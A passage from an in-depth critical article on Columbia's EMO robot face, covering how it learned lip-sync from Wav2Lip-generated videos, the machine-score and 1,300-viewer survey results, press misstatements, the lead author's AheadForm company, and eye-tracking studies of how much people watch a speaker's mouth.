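Diel doubts that robots need humanlike faces. He suggests showing simple expressions as smileys on a screen, which would make a robot likable "without risking an Uncanny Valley". This is also a problem for Lipson's argument, because a robot with a smiley has a face, and so satisfies his prediction, without having realistic lips that could look wrong.

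Lipson bases his case for humanlike robots on the history of computing. People went from punch cards to screens of text, then to graphics and touch, and he sees humanlike robots as a continuation of that trend. The trend is real, but none of the earlier changes required the computer to look like a person.

The paper contains a better reply to Diel, which is that visible lip movements help people understand speech. A smiley cannot supply these, but an animated mouth on a screen could. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods for digital talking faces are highly effective, and that these faces don't have the slow motors and stretchy skin that make EMO hard to control. They did not test whether people understand, trust or like a silicone face more than an animated one, so the case for building the face in silicone is incomplete.

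### Funding and AheadForm

The release and the paper both list the US National Science Foundation's AI Institute for Dynamical Systems as a funder. The release also lists a gift from Amazon to Columbia's AI institute, which is not in the paper's funding statement.

The researchers declare no competing interests. A footnote in their paper gives Hu's present address as AheadForm, Inc., New York, but the release mentions only that he led the study for his PhD.

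Hu founded AheadForm, which makes robot faces. Live Science's *Chinese tech company develops creepy ultra-lifelike robot face* dates the company to 2024, before Hu and colleagues submitted their paper in March 2025. The New York address and the "Chinese company" appear to belong to the same business, because Fundable's map of start-ups hiring in New York lists AheadForm with its Chinese name, 首形科技.

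Live Science's article on EMO cites an "eerily realistic" head from October 2025 as evidence that Hu's team "is not the only one" making humanoids more lifelike. That head is almost certainly the Origin M1, the subject of an earlier Live Science piece. The Origin M1 is made by AheadForm, which is Hu's own company.

The Origin M1 has up to 25 small motors, with cameras in its pupils. AheadForm also makes a "Lan" series, which is more human-looking and designed to keep costs down, and an "Elf" series. According to VnExpress' *China firm unveils humanoid robot head that blinks and mimics human expressions*, the Elf robots have oversized ears and up to 30 degrees of freedom. Hu told Yicai that the company's software, Character Mind, connects any large language model to a robot body and gives it memories and a consistent personality. The company hopes to sell to customer service, education and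 healthcare. On its website, it calls "building trust and rapport with human users" essential in those fields, but Hu and colleagues warn that others could exploit this trust.

AheadForm raised hundreds of millions of yuan in April 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Seeds*, after an earlier round co-led by Ant Group and the China Internet Investment Fund. In July, *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮* (周, 2026) reported another round of similar size, the company's seventh since 2024. The article traces AheadForm's technology back to Emo and notes that the company's products are still mainly heads and upper bodies.

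When Hu made his "close to crossing" claim in the release, he had already founded a company that makes lifelike faces, which the release did not mention. This connection is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not make the claim false or show why he made it.

Some of AheadForm's robots look less plainly artificial than EMO. Elf ears may signal that a robot isn't human, as EMO's blue skin does, but Live Science called the Origin M1 a convincing imitation of a real human face. Spooky (2026) put the robot's price and supposed effect in the headline *This $150,000 Eerily Realistic Humanoid Robot Head Is Making People Uncomfortable*. In September 2026, another of the company's robots, Elf Xuan, sang at a conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Hyper-lifelike humanoid robot sings at Shanghai tech conference* (2026) carried the caption: "Look twice. She's not a human singer." The caption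 treats possible confusion with a human as a selling point, whereas Lipson's lab gave EMO blue skin to prevent it.

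## How EMO learned to move its lips, and how closely it follows its target

EMO learned to lip-sync by copying computer-generated videos of its own face. Hu and colleagues filmed the robot moving its lips at random and used software to generate videos of the same face speaking. They then trained neural networks, without hand-labeled footage, to find motor commands that would make the real face match the generated one.

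### From random movements to speech

EMO's lip mechanism, which has ten degrees of freedom and can push as well as pull, determines which mouth shapes the robot can learn. The upper lip turns outward as it comes down, making the pout people use for "w" and "r", and the lower lip pivots outward as it rises. Hu and colleagues designed the lips to cover 24 consonants and 16 vowels, which they sorted into 12 visible mouth shapes.

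The robot began with motor babbling, random movements that show what its motors do to its face. A camera filmed these movements, and the computer stored each frame with the motor command that produced it. The final training set had 20,000 of these pairs.

Babbling contains no speech, so the team needed a target for EMO to imitate. They turned written text into audio and gave the audio to Wav2Lip, a program that fits an existing video to new speech by masking the lower half of the face in each frame and filling in a new mouth (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020, *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*). Wav2Lip used the babbling footage to produce a synthesised target video in which EMO's own face appears to talk. If the text is "papa", the drawn lips close, open, close and open.

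The engineers trained a variational autoencoder to compare drawn frames with real ones. This kind of neural network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and rebuilds an approximation of the image from it. EMO's latent vectors have 16 numbers. The engineers trained the network on the real frames first and then added 5,173 drawn ones, so that a drawn closed mouth and a real closed mouth would get similar numbers.

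For each drawn frame, the computer then looks for the real frame with the most similar numbers. If L′ₜ is the latent vector of the drawn frame at time t, and Lᵢ is that of real frame number i, the distance between them is

d(L′ₜ, Lᵢ) = ‖L′ₜ − Lᵢ‖₂

In words, subtract one list from the other, square the 16 differences, add them up and take the square root. The best match, i*, is the real frame with the smallest distance:

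i* = arg minᵢ d(L′ₜ, Lᵢ)

The computer already has the motor command for that real frame, so it can use the same command for the drawn one. For the first "p" in "papa", it would pick the frame in which the babbling robot's lips looked most like the drawn closed lips.

Random movements may never have produced a good lip shape for "p", so the team repeated the matching in rounds. Their description is brief, but each round seems to have added random noise to the matched commands to bring the collected movements closer to those of speech. The team judged the results satisfactory after four rounds.

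Choosing the best frame separately for each instant would make the lips jitter, because consecutive matches can come from quite different moments of babbling. A second network, the facial action transformer, smooths the movement. It takes the two previous motor commands and the latent vectors of the current and next target frames, and outputs commands for those two frames.

During training, the transformer's penalty, or loss, has two parts:

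total loss = average command error + λ × closure loss

The weight λ sets how much the closure loss matters. This loss covers the upper lip, lower lip and jaw, and counts errors in only one direction, presumably those that leave the mouth too open. If so, a gap between the lips during "papa" would increase the loss more than pressing the lips too hard.

After training, EMO can say "papa" without searching the old footage. The system makes the audio and the target video, compresses each frame into numbers and passes them to the transformer, which drives the motors. Neither network trained at Columbia takes sound as input. Wav2Lip matches mouth shapes to sounds, and EMO imitates the result. The paper's abstract says the robot infers lip movements "directly from speech audio", but this is true only of the whole system, including Wav2Lip.

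### The YouTube story

Columbia Engineering gave the public a different account, in which the robot first made faces in a mirror and then learned to imitate human lips "by watching hours of YouTube videos". Live Science repeated both steps, as did the Reuters story in The Express Tribune, which described the method as "observational learning". The Independent swapped what the robot learned from each, saying that it learned to use its motors from YouTube and practised lip movements in the mirror. In an email to The Debrief, Lipson said that the AI learns "by watching humans and then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing".

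The mirror is a fair simplification of the camera that filmed the babbling. But Hu and colleagues describe no step in which the robot watches YouTube or any other video of people. In the data published with the paper, they list real images of the robot with their motor commands, synthesised videos of the robot, and the synthesised clips used in the evaluations, but no collection of human videos.

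Human video was used earlier, when Prajwal and colleagues trained Wav2Lip only on LRS2, a collection of about 29 hours of talking faces. The footage comes from BBC television, according to *Attention-Based Lip Audio-Visual Synthesis for Talking Face Generation in the Wild* (2022). Prajwal's team first trained an "expert" network to tell whether lips and sound match, which it did correctly about 91 per cent of the time on test clips. They then trained the part that draws mouths, penalising it whenever the expert network detected a mismatch.

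EMO's lip movements derive indirectly from hours of video of real people. Other researchers had trained Wav2Lip on footage from British television years earlier, and EMO copied only the lip movements Wav2Lip generated. The release may have simplified this, or it may describe other work in the lab that the paper leaves out.

With the method in the paper, showing EMO more conversations would not improve its lip movements, although Hu says in the release that EMO will get better at imitating facial gestures the more it "watches humans conversing". To improve them, somebody would have to retrain or replace Wav2Lip, or add a way for the robot to learn from people directly.

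### How close EMO gets to its target

To measure sync, Hu and colleagues compressed each filmed frame of EMO's three test passages into 16 numbers. They then calculated the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between these numbers and those for the target video, so zero would be a perfect match. To show what a worse score looks like, they compared the result with several baselines, which were either simpler methods or deliberately spoiled versions.

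| Method | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's learned method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Shifted by 0.033 seconds, about one frame | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Nearest landmarks | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random movement | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Jaw driven by loudness | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

The landmarks method also looks for the most similar real frame, but it compares points on the face. These points capture little more than the outline of the lips, so the method can confuse an open mouth that shows teeth with one that doesn't. The loudness method opens the jaw wider for louder sounds, as many talking robots do.

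EMO's method has a much lower error than the alternatives on every passage. On the first, a shift of one frame more than triples the error, so EMO is clearly following the target's timing as well as its lip shapes. EMO's largest error on any frame in that passage, 0.0539, is only slightly above the average error in the shifted version.

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, found the same result on another robot. They rebuilt the Columbia method on their own 34-actuator robot head and retrained it on their own footage. On their first spoken clip, its error was 0.0202, compared with 0.4520 for landmarks, 0.5985 for random movement and 0.6855 for the loudness method. Their newer system did slightly better, at 0.0158. These figures are not directly comparable with Columbia's because the robots and training footage differ.

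In both sets of results, moving the jaw with the loudness of the sound scores worse than moving at random. Hu's team explains that the random commands come from a collection full of speech-like lip shapes, whereas the loudness method moves only the jaw. But when Fu and colleagues asked people to rate their clips out of five for lip sync, the loudness method got 1.69 and random movement got 1.38. Viewers rated both poorly but ranked them in the opposite order to the machine score, so a low error is not a reliable substitute for human opinion.

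The comparison also favours EMO's method because the score is based on the same 16 numbers that the method uses to choose its movements. The landmarks method chooses movements by a different standard, so it is bound to score somewhat worse. This can hardly explain a gap of nearly thirty times, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

No one knows how much a given visual fault changes the score, either. A thin gap between lips that should be shut might barely change the 16 numbers, even though a viewer would see it immediately.

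Most importantly, the target is a computer-made video of EMO, not of a person. A score of zero would mean that the network found no difference between the robot and that video. By copying the video closely, EMO could score well even if the video's mouth were wrong or the whole face were eerie.

### Eleven languages

Hu and colleagues used the same kind of score to test EMO on one sentence each in English and ten other languages, plus a second English sample in an older man's voice. The average error for every other language fell within the error bars for the main English sample. Russian and Chinese varied slightly more than the rest. The team concludes that training mostly on one language can be enough for a robot that has to speak many.

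The result is promising, but the test is lenient. The error bars show how much the error varied from frame to frame within a sentence, so the error for another language could be somewhat higher than for English and still fall inside them. One sentence also can't cover all the sounds of Arabic or Korean.

The test also does little to show whether EMO's Arabic looks right to an Arabic speaker. Wav2Lip generated the mouth shapes, and the score shows only that EMO copied them about as well as the English ones. This suggests that the other languages did not require many lip positions that EMO had failed to learn. To check whether the shapes were correct, the team would have needed native speakers or recordings of people saying the same sentences.

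### "B", "W" and the moment before a sound

Lipson said the team had "particular difficulties" with "B" and "W". But Hu and colleagues write in the paper that the robot "accurately forms the necessary closed-lip shape" for the "m" in "grandma" and the "b" in "blue". Both are bilabial sounds, which, like "p", are made by closing both lips. The paper also reports that EMO moves from one sound to the next without visible lags or abrupt changes.

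Both accounts could be true. The paper's praise refers to particular words in a demonstration film, while Lipson was talking about the work in general. The closure loss may also have reduced a problem that was worse earlier. But Lipson added that these abilities "will likely improve with time and practice", so he evidently did not think the problem was solved. The paper gives no separate error for frames in which the lips should be closed, so its numbers do not show how accurately EMO closes them.

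Some of the word tests were also easier than they seem. English speakers make a "t" with the tongue, but the team chose "hat", "at" and "cat" partly because, they say, a final "t" requires the lips to close briefly. "Papa" is a much better test because a "p" does require the lips to close.

Another group's work suggests that a "b" is hard for any robot because the motors have too little time to shut the lips fully. In *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*, Li, Huang and Li (2026) built a system for Chinese speech on a head with 14 degrees of freedom in the lips and jaw. They note that the opening consonant generally takes up less than a fifth of a Chinese syllable, so their software holds the consonant's lip shape for longer than the sound lasts. EMO also has slow motors and stretchy skin, so it may well face the same problem.

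EMO also lacks a reliable way to prepare for a sound. A human speaker's lips close before the first "p" of "papa" can be heard. This head start is usually 80 to 300 milliseconds, or roughly two to nine frames at the video's apparent rate of 30 frames a second. The transformer receives only the current target frame and the next one, so any earlier preparation must already be in the target video. If Wav2Lip leaves it out, EMO will too, and the error score will not reflect the omission.

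Li and colleagues found a similar fault at the other end of a sentence when they compared their system's output with recordings of people. A human mouth often keeps moving for a moment after the sound stops, but their system stopped too early because it depended on the energy of the audio.

### How other engineers judged robot lips in 2026

Columbia's score lacks that comparison with people. Li and colleagues recorded human speakers reading four short Chinese sentences and checked how closely their software's jaw movements followed the human ones. Their full method reached an average correlation of 0.595, where 1 would be perfect agreement, against 0.155 for a traditional method that blends fixed mouth shapes. On a sentence full of "b" and "m" sounds, it reached 0.602, while the traditional method scored about zero. These figures seem to describe the movements the software generated, before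 motors and silicone could distort them.

The researchers also compared jerk, a standard measure of how abruptly a movement changes, and found that their method produced smoother motion than the recorded humans, at 1.01 against 1.78. They attributed the difference partly to tiny muscle tremors and noise in the recordings. Smooth motion protects the motors, but motion smoother than a person's isn't necessarily more humanlike.

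Other teams compared their robots' lips directly with the sound, using two scores from a network trained to detect mismatched speech. One measures the distance between lips and audio, and the other measures the network's confidence that they match. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SingingBot*, used them on a singing robot that copies a computer-made video of a human singer. Their distance score was 11.095, compared with 12.428 for the best rival method (lower is better). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, reported 10.61 for their own robot. These scores have an advantage over Columbia's measure because they need no drawn target, but such networks learned from human faces and may misjudge a silicone one.

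Three of the four teams also surveyed viewers. Xu and colleagues had 40 people rate their singing robot out of five, and it averaged 3.57 for lip sync but 3.02 for realism. When Fu and colleagues tested methods on the ROSE robot, the Columbia method scored 3.40 for lip sync and 2.98 for realism, while their own scored 3.78 and 3.41. In both studies, every method scored higher for lip sync than for realism, so viewers can evidently accept that the lips fit the sound without finding the performance equally realistic.

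Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by showing 100 people several versions of the same robot conversation, including one in which only the mouth followed the speech. The full version, with a moving neck and a face that reacted while listening, got the highest ratings for overall performance. The team concludes that lip sync alone cannot explain realism. The ratings measured how good the conversation looked, which is not quite the same as realism, but the result agrees with Martina Mara's view that people respond to the whole face.

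No viewers in these studies were asked whether a robot was eerie. Xu and colleagues write that randomly chosen expressions on their robot "produce the Uncanny Valley effect", but that was their own impression. Their viewers rated only realism, emotional resonance and lip sync.

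## What 1,300 viewers were asked to judge

In an online survey, the Columbia team showed 1,300 viewers three clips each of EMO speaking the same words and asked which had the best lip sync. About 62 per cent picked the clip made with the new method. The team did not ask whether the face was eerie.

### How the survey worked

Hu and colleagues describe the survey in the supplement to their paper. They recruited the viewers through an Amazon service that draws on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks online. The viewers included 703 women, 595 men and two people who chose "other". Only 21 viewers were over 45, and two of those were over 60, although the team describes the sample as balanced across age groups. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence of how older people judge EMO, even though the researchers propose elder care as one of its uses.

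The words came from the three passages that ChatGPT wrote for the machine tests. The team cut the recordings into 13 clips of about a sentence each, lasting two to seven seconds, and looped each clip five times. They filmed the robot with its head turned about 30 degrees from the camera, because an angled view makes the depth of lip and jaw movements easier to see.

Each viewer saw one screen with a reference clip at the top, a computer-made video of EMO's face speaking a sentence with ideal lip movements. Three clips of the physical robot appeared below it, one for the new method and one each for the loudness and nearest-landmarks methods from the machine tests. All four videos played at once, and viewers could replay them before choosing one of the three robot clips. Exactly 100 people judged each of the 13 sentences.

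Each viewer answered only once, so the answers are independent of one another, as the team's statistical test requires. But this also means nobody knows how many viewers would have made the same choice a second time.

The team made the reference clip with Heygem, an open-source lip-sync program, but EMO had learned from videos made with Wav2Lip. Viewers therefore compared the robot with a slightly different ideal from the one it had practised. Hu and colleagues say they needed a reference because non-experts judged a robot's face inconsistently without one. They call the reference a consistent benchmark rather than a perfect standard.

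The researchers do not mention shuffling the three robot clips or checking that viewers paid attention. *Beyond Lip Sync* (2026), which used a similar survey layout, reshuffled its eight videos for every viewer and every screen. Without shuffling, people who click the first video they see all add votes to the same method. This would explain the new method's whole lead over the loudness method only if about two in five viewers clicked that way and the new method was always shown first. Careless clicking could have changed the percentages somewhat, but it is unlikely to have changed which method won.

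Hu and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that no past research on robot lip motion had reported human studies. *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation* (Ishi, Liu and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which people judged how natural the lips of an android, Geminoid-F, looked as it spoke. They found the lips more natural when the robot also stretched the corners of its mouth. The Columbia paper cites other work by the same group.

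### Two versions of the question

The supplement contains two descriptions of the viewers' task. In its main text, viewers had to choose the robot clip that "most closely matched the target video" in the quality and timing of its lip motion. According to a screenshot caption, they were asked on screen to choose the version "whose lip synchronization is most accurate with the audio".

Viewers following the first instruction would compare two pictures, which they could do with the sound off. Under the second, they would compare a picture with a sound, using the reference clip only as a guide. If the lips in the reference clip were badly drawn for a "b", only viewers following the first instruction should prefer a robot that copied the mistake. The two instructions probably favoured the same clip most of the time, but it is unclear whether the 1,300 answers measure resemblance to a synthetic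 video, agreement with speech or a mixture of the two.

### The result

| Method | All viewers (1,300) | Women (703) | Men (595) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 812 (62.46%) | 384 (54.6%) | 426 (71.6%) |
| Loudness | 301 (23.15%) | 183 (26.0%) | 118 (19.8%) |
| Nearest landmarks | 187 (14.38%) | 136 (19.3%) | 51 (8.6%) |

The first column includes the two viewers who chose "other", both of whom picked the new method.

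To check that this was not luck, Hu and colleagues used a chi-square test, which measures how far a set of counts is from what chance would produce. If viewers had no preference, each method should get about a third of the 1,300 choices, or 433.3. For each method, the test takes the difference between the actual and the expected count, squares it and divides by the expected count:

- New method: (812 − 433.3)² ÷ 433.3 = 330.90
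- Loudness: (301 − 433.3)² ÷ 433.3 = 40.41
- Nearest landmarks: (187 − 433.3)² ÷ 433.3 = 140.03

The three add up to 511.34, the figure in the supplement. If viewers were choosing at random among three options, the total would average about 2 and exceed 6 only about one time in twenty. The chance of it reaching 511 would be about 1 in 10¹¹¹, so they clearly did not choose at random.

The number would be the same if the landmarks method had won 812 votes and the new method 187. It also grows with the size of the survey, so 130 viewers with the same preferences would have produced a total of about 51.

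The percentages are a better guide to how strong the preference was. Allowing for sampling error, probably between 60 and 65 per cent of viewers like these would prefer the new method. This is a large lead, and the team's separate comparisons with each of the other methods confirm it. But 488 people, more than a third, preferred one of the two cruder methods. If EMO's mouth moved "exactly like a human", as Live Science wrote, fewer viewers would probably have chosen a jaw that flaps with the volume or a method that often gets the lips wrong.

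### Differences between sentences

The new method came first on all 13 sentences, with 54 to 72 per cent of the votes. It did best on the sentence "My design is to assist and learn not to feel or be conscious".

Hu and colleagues attribute the variation to the sounds in each sentence. They report that the new method averaged 67.6 per cent on five clips with many closed and rounded lips, where good lip shapes are easy to see. On five clips with more open vowels and hissing sounds, it averaged 57.4 per cent.

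The figures do not support this explanation, though it is plausible. The first group is the five clips on which the new method did best, and the second is the five on which it did worst. The remaining three, with 62 or 63 per cent, are in neither group. Dividing the clips by score in this way would produce a gap whatever the sounds were. The labels do not fit the groups well either. The team lists the same main sounds for clips 4 and 5, but puts clip 4 in the low group and clip 5 in the high one. It does the same with clips 10 and 13.

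The differences between sentences may be due to chance. If the true share of viewers choosing the new method were 62 per cent for every sentence, groups of 100 viewers would usually give results between about 53 and 72 per cent, almost exactly the range the team found. The survey therefore cannot show whether EMO's "b" and "w", the sounds Lipson called difficult, look better or worse than the rest.

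### Women and men

About 55 per cent of women chose the new method, compared with 72 per cent of men. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so the 17-point difference needs an explanation. Hu and colleagues report the counts but do not discuss the gap.

The published figures give no basis for explaining the difference between the women's and men's answers, because they do not show which sentences each group judged or whether the groups differed in age. In the supplement, Hu and colleagues promise the complete dataset and detailed annotations, but their public data archive lists robot images, motor commands and synthesised videos, with no file of individual answers.

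Women and men both ranked the new method first, loudness second and landmarks last. The gap between them mainly shows that the 62 per cent is an average of two quite different figures, and that a sample with more women would probably have given a lower average.

### Where viewers and the machine score disagree

The new method came first in both the viewers' votes and the machine score, but the other two methods ranked in opposite orders. The landmarks method had a much lower machine-scored error than the loudness method on all three passages, yet viewers preferred loudness by 301 votes to 187. Loudness got more votes than landmarks on 12 of the 13 sentences and tied on the other, so one odd clip cannot explain the preference.

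This result is more surprising given the reference clip at the top of the screen, a synthetic video of EMO's face. The landmarks method is designed to copy that video, while the loudness method uses only the sound. Viewers who were simply matching the robot to the clip should have favored the landmarks method. Perhaps many viewers judged the lips against the audio instead.

An experiment on animated heads suggests another possible reason. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptually Accurate 3D Talking Head Generation*, had people choose between two versions of a talking head. In one, the lips kept perfect time but did not open wider for louder speech. In the other, they opened wider but were a tenth of a second out of time. People chose the second version 82.6 per cent of the time. The loudness method gets this one thing right by opening EMO's jaw further when the voice is louder. The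 landmarks method may also look jerky, because it picks each frame separately. Nobody has tested either explanation on EMO.

The machine score may also be more sensitive to timing than people are, since a shift of 33 milliseconds raises the error sharply. According to earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite, people notice a mismatch only when speech runs more than about 50 milliseconds ahead of the lips or more than about 220 milliseconds behind them. The Columbia survey left out the time-shifted versions, so it does not show how much delay viewers would accept from a robot.

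Viewers of another robot, surveyed by Fu and colleagues, ranked the two crude methods in the opposite order. They gave landmarks 2.05 out of five for lip sync, against 1.69 for loudness, which agrees with the machine score. They also rated landmarks higher for realism and emotional resonance. The robot, the sentences and the form of the question all differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. The safest conclusion is that the machine score can separate a good method from poor ones but is unreliable for ranking the poor ones.

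### Why a preference does not show that EMO avoids the valley

Hu and colleagues wanted to find out whether their method improved on simpler ones, and it did. They were not trying to prove "a certain benchmark of realism".

Live Science introduces the survey by saying that many roboticists have failed to create a convincing humanoid, so EMO had to be shown to real people before its unveiling. This makes the survey sound like a test that EMO passed, and a reader could easily conclude that the robot "avoids" the uncanny valley because viewers found it convincing.

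The new method could have received the same 812 votes whether EMO disturbed everybody or nobody, because viewers had to pick one of three clips and could not answer "none of these". A viewer who found all three deeply unpleasant and one who found them all charming would both pick the clip with the best lip sync, which is probably the new method's.

The survey also cannot test whether EMO's whole face is eerie, because all three robot clips show the same silicone skin, eyes and head. If the eyes are lifeless, they are lifeless in every clip and cannot affect which one viewers choose. Keeping these features the same is sensible in a comparison of lip movements, because it leaves only the mouth to judge.

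Viewers saw no human face on the screen. Even the ideal at the top was a synthetic EMO, so they had no chance to rate how closely the robot's speech resembled a person's. To learn whether the lips look human, the team would have needed at least a recording of someone saying the same sentence. The survey in *Beyond Lip Sync* used a real recording as its reference and had separate questions for lip sync and realism, though it tested animated portraits rather than robots.

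The separate questions matter because good sync does not guarantee realism. Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025), in *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, collected 3,519 choices in which people picked the more realistic of two talking-head videos. Wav2Lip, the program used to train EMO's lip movements, gets top scores on the standard automatic lip-sync measures, but it was among the methods people chose least. Across the 17 methods, people's choices correlated much more closely with the visual quality of the mouth and the movement of the head than with any measure of lip sync. This may be partly because the automatic scores measure sync poorly.

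In the robot survey by Zhang and colleagues, the mouth-only version scored 5.5 to 6.1 out of ten for overall performance, while the full version scored 7.9 to 8.3. The Columbia survey could not have detected this kind of weakness.

Even if the viewers had found EMO more humanlike with the new method, they could have felt less comfortable watching it, according to Mori's curve. A viewer could choose the new method for its accuracy and still find it the creepiest of the three.

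The survey also didn't measure liking or trust, and nobody talked with the robot. Watching a sentence five times in a row, beside three other versions of the same face, is a good way to spot lip errors. But it is very different from talking with a robot face to face, which is what the researchers want people to do.

The team's claims about the uncanny valley do not rest on the survey. Columbia Engineering's press release does not mention the 1,300 viewers. In the paper, Hu and colleagues credit the robot's complex lip shapes with reducing some of the uncanny valley risk, but they do not measure unease.

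If viewers had also rated how eerie each clip was, the team could have tested Lipson's idea that "it's the lips" by checking whether the best-synced version was the least disturbing. To find out whether EMO as a whole avoids the uncanny valley, the team would also have needed ratings of human faces and other robots, some more humanlike than EMO and some less.

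## How much people watch a speaker's mouth

The Columbia engineers justify their work on lips partly by how much people watch a speaker's mouth. Columbia Engineering's press release opens with the claim that "almost half of our attention" in face-to-face conversation goes to lip motion. The figure comes from an experiment in which people watched videos with loud background noise. People look at the mouth much less in quiet conversation.

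### Where "almost half" comes from

The release gives no source for the figure. Hu and colleagues also write in their abstract that lip motion captures nearly half of our visual attention during conversation. They are more careful in the introduction, where they write that people look at the mouth more in noisy places, about 50 to 55 per cent of the time, and cite a 1998 experiment. Neither the abstract nor the release mentions noise.

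Nautilus kept the loud-environment condition when it wrote that people look at a speaker's mouth up to half the time. The Independent left the condition out, as did Bild's article on the engineering site Hackster. The Debrief went further and wrote that most people focus on lip movements in face-to-face conversation.

In the 1998 experiment, five native speakers of English and five of Japanese watched videos of a person delivering monologues of about 40 seconds each, written to sound like talk at a party. The experimenters added recorded party voices and music at four levels, from none to loud enough to make the speech hard to follow. Goggles tracked the viewers' eyes. After each monologue, viewers answered two multiple-choice questions with hand gestures, because speaking would have shifted the goggles.

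People looked at the mouth 55 per cent of the time in high noise and 35 per cent in low noise, as Viktorsson, Valtakari and colleagues (2023) summarise the result in *Stable eye versus mouth preference in a live speech-processing task*. With no added noise, the figure was also about 35 per cent. The experimenters had expected viewers to watch only the lips when the noise was loudest, and were surprised that viewers still looked at the eyes 45 per cent of the time. One of the Japanese viewers never looked at the mouth.

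Even 35 per cent may overstate how much viewers looked at the lips themselves, because the experimenters counted everything below a line halfway between the speaker's eyes and mouth as "mouth", including the chin and lower cheeks. The viewers were also watching a recording, sometimes projected at five times life size, rather than having a conversation, so the speaker could not look back at them or wait for a reply.

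"Almost half" is therefore a fair description of someone straining to hear a recorded stranger over a loud party, but a poor one of someone talking with a robot in a quiet room.

### Eye tracking in live conversations

Live Science gave a very different figure from the one in the release. It cited a 2021 eye-tracking study in which people looked at their partner's face 87 per cent of the time, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent "of that time" on the mouth. It did not name the study, but the numbers match those in *Evaluation of an eye tracking setup for studying visual attention* (Vehlen, Spenthof and colleagues, 2021).

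Vehlen and colleagues tested whether an eye tracker on a table, rather than on the participant's head, could follow a person's gaze through a real conversation. In one part of the study, 42 young women each talked with a female research assistant for about 17 minutes, taking turns to answer set questions. While listening, the participants looked at the assistant's eyes 46 per cent of the time, and at the mouth, the nose and the rest of the face 10 to 15 per cent of the time each.

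Live Science made a small mistake with these figures. The shares for the parts of the face add up to the 87 per cent for the whole face, so they are percentages of all the listening time. Listeners looked at the mouth for about 11 to 17 per cent of the time they spent looking at the face. In this study, "almost half" is the right figure for the eyes.

Other researchers have found that people look at the mouth more. In *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction* (2018), Rogers, Speelman and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on pairs of people who had just met and let them talk for four minutes about whatever they liked. They obtained good recordings from 49 people. When listeners looked at their partner's face, they spent 34 per cent of that time on the mouth and 43 per cent on the eyes. When they were speaking, the mouth's share fell to 29 per cent,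 and they looked away from the face much more often.

Viktorsson and colleagues found the most looking at the mouth, but they gave people a harder task. An experimenter sat across a table from each of 38 adults and read out 25 sentences in English and the same 25 in Finnish, a language none of the adults knew. The participants had to remember as many sentences as they could. They looked at the mouth for about 24 of the 65 seconds of English, and at the eyes for 12. The experimenter looked down at the page for most of the reading, which may have made the eyes less interesting than usual.

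The table converts these results into shares of the total time, including time spent looking away. The figures for Rogers and colleagues are approximate because they combine two averages.

| Situation | Mouth | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, no added noise (1998) | 35% | 65% |
| Watching a video, loudest noise (1998) | 55% | 45% |
| Listening in conversation (Vehlen and colleagues) | 10–15% | 46% |
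| Listening in conversation (Rogers and colleagues) | 31% | 39% |
| Speaking in conversation (Rogers and colleagues) | 21% | 34% |
| Memorising English sentences (Viktorsson and colleagues) | 36% | 18% |
| Memorising Finnish sentences (Viktorsson and colleagues) | 40% | 17% |

Viewers direct as much as half of their gaze at the mouth only in the loudest noise. The figures vary partly because researchers define the mouth differently. Vehlen and colleagues counted only gaze close to it, whereas the 1998 team counted gaze anywhere in the lower part of the picture. But even if Vehlen and colleagues had counted every look at the face that missed the eyes as a look at the mouth, their figure would be only 41 per cent.

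A smaller study also puts the share of time people spend looking at the mouth well below half. Dolan (2023), in *Eye-tracking study sheds light on gaze patterns in conversations*, describes an experiment with seven pairs of people. They spent more time looking away from their partner's face than at it, according to McGill University, where the researchers worked. When partners did look at each other's faces, they looked about equally often at the mouth and the eyes. If that holds for all their looks at the face, they spent less than a quarter of the total time looking at the mouth. *A dual mobile eye tracking study on natural eye contact*, the published paper, adds that people looked at their partner's mouth more when the partner was speaking.

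### Eye-watchers and mouth-watchers

People vary widely around these averages. Rogers and colleagues describe a continuum from people who look almost entirely at the eyes to people who look almost entirely at the mouth, with many in between. Each person's habit is stable. Among the 27 participants who had several conversations, consistency from one conversation to the next was 0.80 for looking at the mouth and 0.88 for looking at the eyes, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent.

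Viktorsson and colleagues measured the same preference with a simple index:

eye–mouth index = time on eyes ÷ (time on eyes + time on mouth)

Gaze was scored from 0, for looking only at the mouth, to 1, for looking only at the eyes. The average was 0.47 while the experimenter explained the task, 0.37 during the English sentences and 0.32 during the Finnish ones. People therefore looked more at the mouth when they had to work at listening, though the difference between the two languages was small enough to be chance. Those who scored high in one language nearly always scored high in the other. During the English sentences, one participant looked at the mouth for less than a second and another for more than a minute.

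One person may therefore look straight at EMO's faulty lip movements while another sees them only at the edge of vision. Age may also affect where people look. In the study by Rogers and colleagues, four people over 55 looked very little at the eyes and a great deal at the mouth. The researchers suggest that they may have been lip-reading because of hearing trouble. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but if it is real, EMO's lips would matter most in elder care.

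People are poor judges of where they look during a conversation. Rogers and colleagues asked 171 students how much of a short conversation they had spent in mutual eye contact, and the average answer was 72 per cent. In the tracked conversations, the average was 12 per cent. Most of what feels like eye contact is probably two people looking at each other's faces in general.

### Seeing lips without looking at them

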